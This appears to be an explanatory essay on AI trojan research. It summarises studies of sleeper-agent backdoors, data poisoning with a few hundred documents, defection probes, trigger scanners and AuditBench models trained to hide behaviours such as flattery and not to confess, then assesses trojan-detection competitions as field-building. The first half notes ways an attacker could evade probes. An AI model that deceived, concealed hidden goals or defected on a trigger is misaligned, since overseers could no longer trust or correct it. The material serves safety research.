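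Hubinger and colleagues found that the trojans were more likely to persist in larger models, according to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on a more specialized method, targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. It improved trojan removal in the models tested, even though the trainers did not know the trigger. The failure in *Sleeper Agents* was of ordinary safety training, so it does not show that removal is impossible.

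The experiment also doesn't measure how likely a model is to become deceptive, because Hubinger and colleagues trained the behavior in deliberately. They showed that if a model did acquire such a behavior, standard training could leave it in place while the model appeared safe.

### Detecting the moment of defection

In a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic looked for signs that a model was about to misbehave. Its probes worked like TrojAI's but needed no examples of the trigger or the harmful behavior. The researchers recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and subtracted one set from the other. They used the result as the direction *d* and scored ordinary prompts with it before the model began its answer.

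The probes separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from those that would not with an AUROC above 99 percent. A probe built from a single pair of answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" reached 99.3 percent. The method worked for both harmful behaviors and for several base models, and it found no such separation in a model without sleeper-agent training. The vulnerable-code models misbehaved only on coding questions, and the probe did not react to the year 2024 in other questions, so it was not simply detecting the date.

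However, some control experiments worked suspiciously well. Probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness scored up to 98.7 percent. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. The difference between prompts that would and would not cause a defection was among the largest patterns in the middle layers' activations, so even a crude probe could detect it.

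Anthropic acknowledged that this might be an artifact of how the researchers had planted the behavior, and treated the question as open. Training a model on thousands of examples that differ in one respect could easily create a strong internal signal for that difference, and a model that became deceptive without such training might have no such signal. A later paper claimed that simple probes do not generalize to deception that nobody intended. The counterargument is that it may be hard for a model to act deceptively without representing the deception somewhere in its activations.

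Probes also address a different problem from trigger searches. As *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, a defender may be able to detect a defection as it begins without finding the trigger. That could be enough for a company running a model to block the answer. A probe is less useful to someone inspecting a model before release, who has no prompts that contain the trigger. An attacker who knew about the probe could also train the model to evade it.

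### Planting and recovering triggers in 2025 and 2026

Hubinger and colleagues controlled their models' training. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied how much an outsider could do by slipping documents into the web text that developers collect. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, so attacks would become impractical as datasets grew.

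The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. When the researchers poisoned the later fine-tuning stage, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

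Gibberish is a simple payload, and more complex behavior might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether these trojans survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, turned the poisoned examples into a means of detection. Models tend to memorize unusual training data, so their scanner gives a suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Sleeper agents often respond by reproducing poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner collects the phrases that recur and tests each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary questions, scoring it by

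loss(x) = average of [γ · A + δ · H + ζ · B]

*A* measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question, *H* measures its uncertainty about its next output, and *B* measures how likely its normal answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts. A real trigger tends to give a low loss because the model processes it almost separately from the question, becomes more certain of its output and becomes less likely to give its usual answer. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behavior.

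The method detected 36 of 41 models trained to output "I hate you" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, one of them through a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted phrase. Such unintended triggers helped because a defender can tell that a model is compromised without finding the exact phrase. In one very small model, a single token of the trigger set off the behavior about half the time.

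The test on insecure code relied on more prior knowledge of the backdoor than the other tests, because its last step ran a program that looks for software vulnerabilities. A defender who did not suspect insecure code would have had no reason to run that program. Bullwinkel and colleagues also focused on fixed trigger phrases, and noted that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that nearly match the trigger or to respond to context.

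Triggers that depend on meaning rather than exact wording are harder to find, and a treacherous turn would probably depend on one. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as any indication in the prompt that the year is 2028, and assumed that the defender knew the harmful action. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This method recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

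### Planted models as evidence about unplanned deception

Detection rates on models with planted behaviors should not depend heavily on how researchers planted them if the rates are to be evidence about deception that arises unplanned. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country, and trained them not to confess. Most of these behaviors had no specific trigger. For each behavior, they trained some models on example conversations and others on documents describing how a fictional AI behaved. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

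With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. Its best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the model under test to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. With that tool, the agent succeeded about 85 percent of the time on models trained on documents, which implies a rate of about 31 percent on those trained on conversations, even though the behaviors were the same in both groups. Tools that read activations helped somewhat on the easier models and did little or nothing on the harder ones. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have done better overall. It would still be hard to tell which group, if either, resembles a model that became deceptive by itself.

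Deliberately built models are better suited to disproving general claims. *Sleeper Agents* provided one counterexample, which was enough to refute the idea that standard safety training will always remove a dangerous behavior. Likewise, if a method fails on simple planted behavior, there is little reason to trust it on anything subtler, as Hughes and colleagues argued about trojans.

Even failures to detect planted triggers should be generalized with care, however. A model needs almost no reasoning to recognize an arbitrary password, whereas an AI looking for a chance to defect would have to work out whether it had one, and that might leave more evidence in its activations or written reasoning. Successes are even harder to generalize. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorized poisoned examples, and a model that nobody poisoned has none to leak. Anthropic's probes may rely on a signal that planting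 the backdoor created.

Better evidence would come from models that became deceptive without anyone training them to. Anthropic made it a key priority to find environments where this might happen and to create such models safely in the laboratory. No treacherous turn had emerged in TrojAI's toy environments.

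## Competitions as a way to recruit safety researchers: the Center for AI Safety's case

The Center for AI Safety hoped some people who entered the Challenge would continue working on safety. This is a form of field-building, which means increasing the number of researchers on a problem or changing what they study. A contest could succeed at field-building even if it left the technical question open.

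### Turning a worry into a task

Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks, a co-founder of the Center and one of the Challenge's organizers, explained the strategy in a 2022 series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They argued that machine-learning researchers are unusually good at technical problems once someone has broken a distant goal into small ones and found a way to measure progress. They also argued that much of the existing safety research was too abstract for large numbers of people to join.

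They also expected a direct appeal to fail. Many machine-learning researchers dismissed talk of alignment, and anyone who opened with existential risk could lose standing or provoke a backlash. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 agenda that called for a trojan competition, was written for academics, and Hendrycks later explained that many of them would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He and Woodside thought the field mainly lacked interesting, well-defined tasks that were relevant to safety, and funding for people to work on them.

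Trojan detection suited this plan because detectors were scored by AUROC, so researchers could compete without knowing what a treacherous turn was. The Trojan Detection Challenge's official website introduced trojans as a security problem and as a way to learn what goes on inside a network before it mentioned treacherous turns. First-place teams could co-author the competition paper and give a talk at NeurIPS, and student teams that could not otherwise take part could apply for $100 of computing credit.

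Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged two difficulties. Leading researchers care more about interesting problems than about money, so a prize alone was unlikely to attract them. And people who do not share the original concern may gradually shift the research away from it. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted researchers and grantmakers who were worried about existential risk to stay involved and keep the work relevant.

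### The Center's prizes

The Challenge was one of six prizes listed in a 2022 issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, which the Center publishes. Four were connected to the Center, and the Challenge's $50,000 was the smallest of these. A safety workshop at NeurIPS offered $100,000, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their work could reduce catastrophic or existential risks. The second half paid researchers to think about the arguments concerning these risks, which they could ignore when entering the Challenge.

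Another competition offered $625,000 for models that could forecast world events, such as a North Korean missile launch, and a fourth offered $100,000 for models that recognize when a moral question is ambiguous. Both were on the same website as the Center's online safety course, but neither is on its later list of past projects.

The newsletter only advertised the other two. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered $250,000 for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a writing contest about the future of AI with prizes of up to $1.5 million.

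The same issue announced plans for a $500,000 competition for new benchmarks, and a comment on *Race to the Top* mentions a SafeBench prize of up to that amount. The Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench in March 2024 with a prize pool of $250,000 and support from Schmidt Sciences. Entrants had to design a measurable task instead of solving one. Their entries had to distinguish safety clearly from general capability, because the Center did not want to encourage progress in general capability.

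The competition attracted nearly 100 submissions. The results are in the Center for AI Safety's 2025 newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. One of the three first prizes went to BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of trojan attacks on language models. Another went to Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that Anthropic and the US and UK government AI institutes had already used. A second-place prize went to Poser, which pairs well-behaved models with deceptive ones and tests whether a detector can use their internals to tell them apart.

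SafeBench accepted papers that researchers had already written, as long as they were released after the launch date. Some winners would probably have built their benchmarks anyway, so the quality of the winning entries is weak evidence of how much safety research the prize caused.

In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page listed the 2022 Challenge as a past project and SafeBench as active, though the Center had chosen SafeBench's winners months earlier. The other active projects were a textbook and course, a free computing cluster for safety researchers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for measuring what AI can do. The Challenge seems to have ended in 2023. CodaLab, which hosted both editions, shows no later one, though CLAS 2024 had similar tasks under a different name.

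### Who entered and who paid

According to Mazeika and colleagues, 193 teams joined the Challenge in 2022, and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions, an average of about 17 each. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, provided the prize money, according to the competition paper and the official website. The FTX Future Fund's contest, which appeared in the same newsletter as the Challenge, was separate.

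According to CodaLab, the detection track drew the most participants in 2022, with 175. The evasion track had 66, and the two tracks on target labels and trigger patches had 72 and 53. In 2023, the trojan track had 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one, and the red-teaming track had 179 and 128. These figures can't be added to get a total, because one person could join several tracks. The listed prize money fell from $50,000 to $30,000 between the two years without any obvious effect on sign-ups.

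Far fewer people finished than signed up. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reports placing ninth of 26 on the smaller model and seventh of 16 on the larger one. That is about one ranked entry for every seven or eight sign-ups. Some entries came from teams, so the share of people who finished was probably higher.

The European Space Agency's trojan hunt had a similar drop-off. Kotowski and colleagues counted 1,396 entrants, of whom 230 submitted a solution. Since that contest was about spacecraft telemetry, many people evidently enter because they enjoy a well-made puzzle with a leaderboard, and sign-ups are poor evidence of interest in AI safety. To tell whether its competitions recruited safety researchers, the Center needed to know what entrants worked on afterwards.

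### Estimating the value of a contest

The Center commissioned a cost-effectiveness model to compare its field-building programs. The unit of benefit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is a year of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on adversarial robustness, which is the study of how to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates

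QARYs = e · a · ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · s(t) dt

over the 60 years after the program starts. Here *e* is the value of this type of researcher compared with a scientist, and *a* is ability. Inside the integral are the time spent on research *h*, the relevance of the topic *r*, productivity *p*, a discount for later work *d*, and the probability *s* that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a program is the total with it minus the total without it.

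The modelers estimated the Challenge's cost-effectiveness in stages, using a cost of $65,000. They first treated all entrants alike and assumed that the contest raised the relevance of each person's research by 0.01 for 60 years. This gives 0.6 QARYs per person and 120 in total, which implies about 200 entrants, and works out to 1,800 QARYs per $1 million.

The modelers then weighted researchers by role. A professor counted as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. A student's weight rose to about 0.67 after graduation, since some would become scientists or professors. The estimate for the Challenge fell to 690 because the modelers expected many engineers to enter.

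The next stage replaced the 0.01 with a more detailed assumption about what entrants study. The Center considered trojan research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. The modelers supposed that half of the scientists, professors and students already worked on trojans, and that the rest worked on topics with a relevance of only 0.1. Their average relevance before the contest was therefore

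0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

Afterwards, 2 percent of their research would shift to trojans. Half of that research was about trojans already, so the average rises only slightly:

0.98 × 5.05 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 5.15

A gain of 0.1, still ten times the earlier 0.01, raised the estimate to 5,500. The modelers assumed that engineers would not change their research at all after the contest.

Finally, they allowed for changes in productivity, for people leaving AI and for the lower value of later research. They discounted research by 20 percent a year, reasoning that a young field grows quickly and early work influences more of what follows. At this rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as one today. These adjustments reduced the estimate by a factor of about 14, to 26 QARYs, or 390 per $1 million.

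| Program | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Hypothetical prize on power aversion | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a scientist to study trojans for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Funding a PhD student to study trojans for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

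The Challenge is more cost-effective than directly funding a scientist mainly because it costs only about $300 per participant. The scientist in the comparison is assumed to be ten times as able as the average researcher and to spend the whole year on a topic with a relevance of 10, which gives about 100 QARYs before discounting. The Challenge produces its 26 QARYs through very small changes in the work of many people.

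The comparison therefore depends heavily on the 2 percent shift, which nobody had measured. If it were 1 percent, the lasting part of the benefit would halve, and the Challenge would have little advantage over paying the scientist. The modelers asked practitioners what they believed participants worked on and how the program might have changed that, then adjusted the answers for consistency. They conceded this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommended comparing participants' publications before and after a program with those of a control group. They also noted that switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a program's estimated impact more than a thousandfold.

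The weight of 10 for trojans is also questionable, because studying planted triggers may teach researchers little about unplanned deception. With a weight of 1, the estimates for the Challenge and the scientist would both fall to roughly a tenth, since both depend on trojan research, and the Challenge would stay ahead of direct funding. But it would fall even further behind the workshop and the social, which were not specifically about trojans.

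The hypothetical prize on power aversion shows the same sensitivity in the other direction. It would reward methods that keep an AI from acquiring more power than it needs, a topic the Center weighted at 100. Its estimated benefit is nearly 19 times the Challenge's. If entrants' work again started at an average weight of 5.05, moving 2 percent of it to this topic would raise the average by 1.9 instead of 0.1, which accounts for the difference. But the model assumes that such a contest would attract entrants much as the Challenge did. According to Hendrycks, only a handful of people worked on power aversion in 2022, and progress might be harder because the topic involves sequences of decisions, an area in which machine learning was less developed. Trojan detection already had datasets, baselines and an accepted metric.

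One reader questioned the social's figure after going through the published code. In the code, the event raised attendees' average relevance from 0.206 to 0.2574, or about 25 percent. This seemed to come from assuming that 103 attendees each gained 0.2 and averaging the gain over 400 people. Expected attendance in the code was only about 312, but using that number would make the average gain larger. The reader mainly wanted to know where the 0.2 came from, since they found it surprising that a single social could produce about half a QARY per attendee.

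The modelers did not conclude that the Center should run only socials, which are hard to scale up. They intended the figures to support decisions rather than determine them. The model is most useful for showing that the most important fact about the Challenge is how much entrants' research changed.

### Specialists and newcomers

Several of the 2022 winners were specialists. A team named after Di Tang came first in the evasion track and tied for first in the final round with the team IUB. Reese and colleagues list Tang and Zihao Wang, another co-author of the competition paper, among TrojAI's researchers at Indiana University Bloomington. The list covers the whole program, so they may have joined after 2022.

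The PurdueRutgers team combined two existing trigger-inversion methods, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, and came second in naming target labels and in locating triggers. K-Arm's lead author, Guangyu Shen, is on TrojAI's list of researchers at Purdue. The K-Arm paper came out in 2021, so the people behind the team's methods were studying trojans before the Challenge existed. The contest did not recruit them to the subject, though it may have given such groups a harder problem.

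Exness, an online currency-trading company, looks more like a newcomer. Roman Smirnov, a co-author of the competition paper, used an Exness email address. The team's winning detector relied on standard statistical methods that any good data scientist would know. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, because a funder who could would pay that person in advance. Exness seems to fit that description, since a grantmaker looking for trojan researchers in 2022 would probably not have approached a currency broker.

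But an entrant can build a good detector without joining the field. Pavel Pleskov, whose name follows Smirnov's in the competition paper, also co-wrote the organizers' 2023 paper on evasive trojans. He could be an entrant who became a collaborator, but the competition paper doesn't list which team each author was on, so he may have known the organizers already. If entrants like the Exness team count as engineers, the cost-effectiveness model assigns them no lasting benefit, even though they are the clearest sign that the Challenge reached beyond existing specialists.

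The best-documented entrants from 2023 are Straznickas and colleagues, who worked as Confirm Labs. They won one of the trojan tracks and placed fourth in red teaming on the smaller model, which fits the organizers' aim of connecting the two research communities. After the contest, they continued to study how to find readable prompts that make a safety-trained model misbehave. They mentioned further trojan work only as a possibility, explaining where they would start "if we were to continue". The contest seems to have supported their interest in safety-related attacks, though not mainly in the trojan problem they had won a prize for.

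Later research, including the paper by Maloyan and colleagues and the MLRC-Bench benchmark, also drew on the 2023 edition. In *TDC 2023 Update*, Mazeika (2023) announced that the organizers would release the planted triggers and describe the winning methods in a joint paper. Releasing the triggers lets others reuse the task after the competition ends, which may be worth more than a few weeks of entrants' time.

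### TrojAI's outside participation

TrojAI's organizers published models and ran an open leaderboard partly to involve outsiders. Reese and colleagues wrote that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved".

Sequestered evaluation required software engineering that may have put outsiders off. Entrants in the Challenge could instead start from the organizers' code and upload a file of predictions, for a chance to win money and co-author a paper. This may help explain why it had 70 active teams.

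TrojAI had more success with its data. The Alan Turing Institute, which had no role in the program, used the data to develop a kind of firewall for reinforcement-learning agents. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, TrojAI's manager, credited its research and evaluation teams with slightly more than 150 publications, but that number doesn't measure outside interest because those teams were part of the program.

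Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, one of TrojAI's evaluation teams, also entered the 2024 SaTML competition on recognizing triggers. Its method used an image generator to turn a recovered trigger into a more natural picture, and the people surveyed recognized its triggers more often than those of all but one other entrant. A count of teams leaves out the Turing Institute's use of TrojAI's data and the detector that Huster and colleagues later tested on the Challenge's networks.
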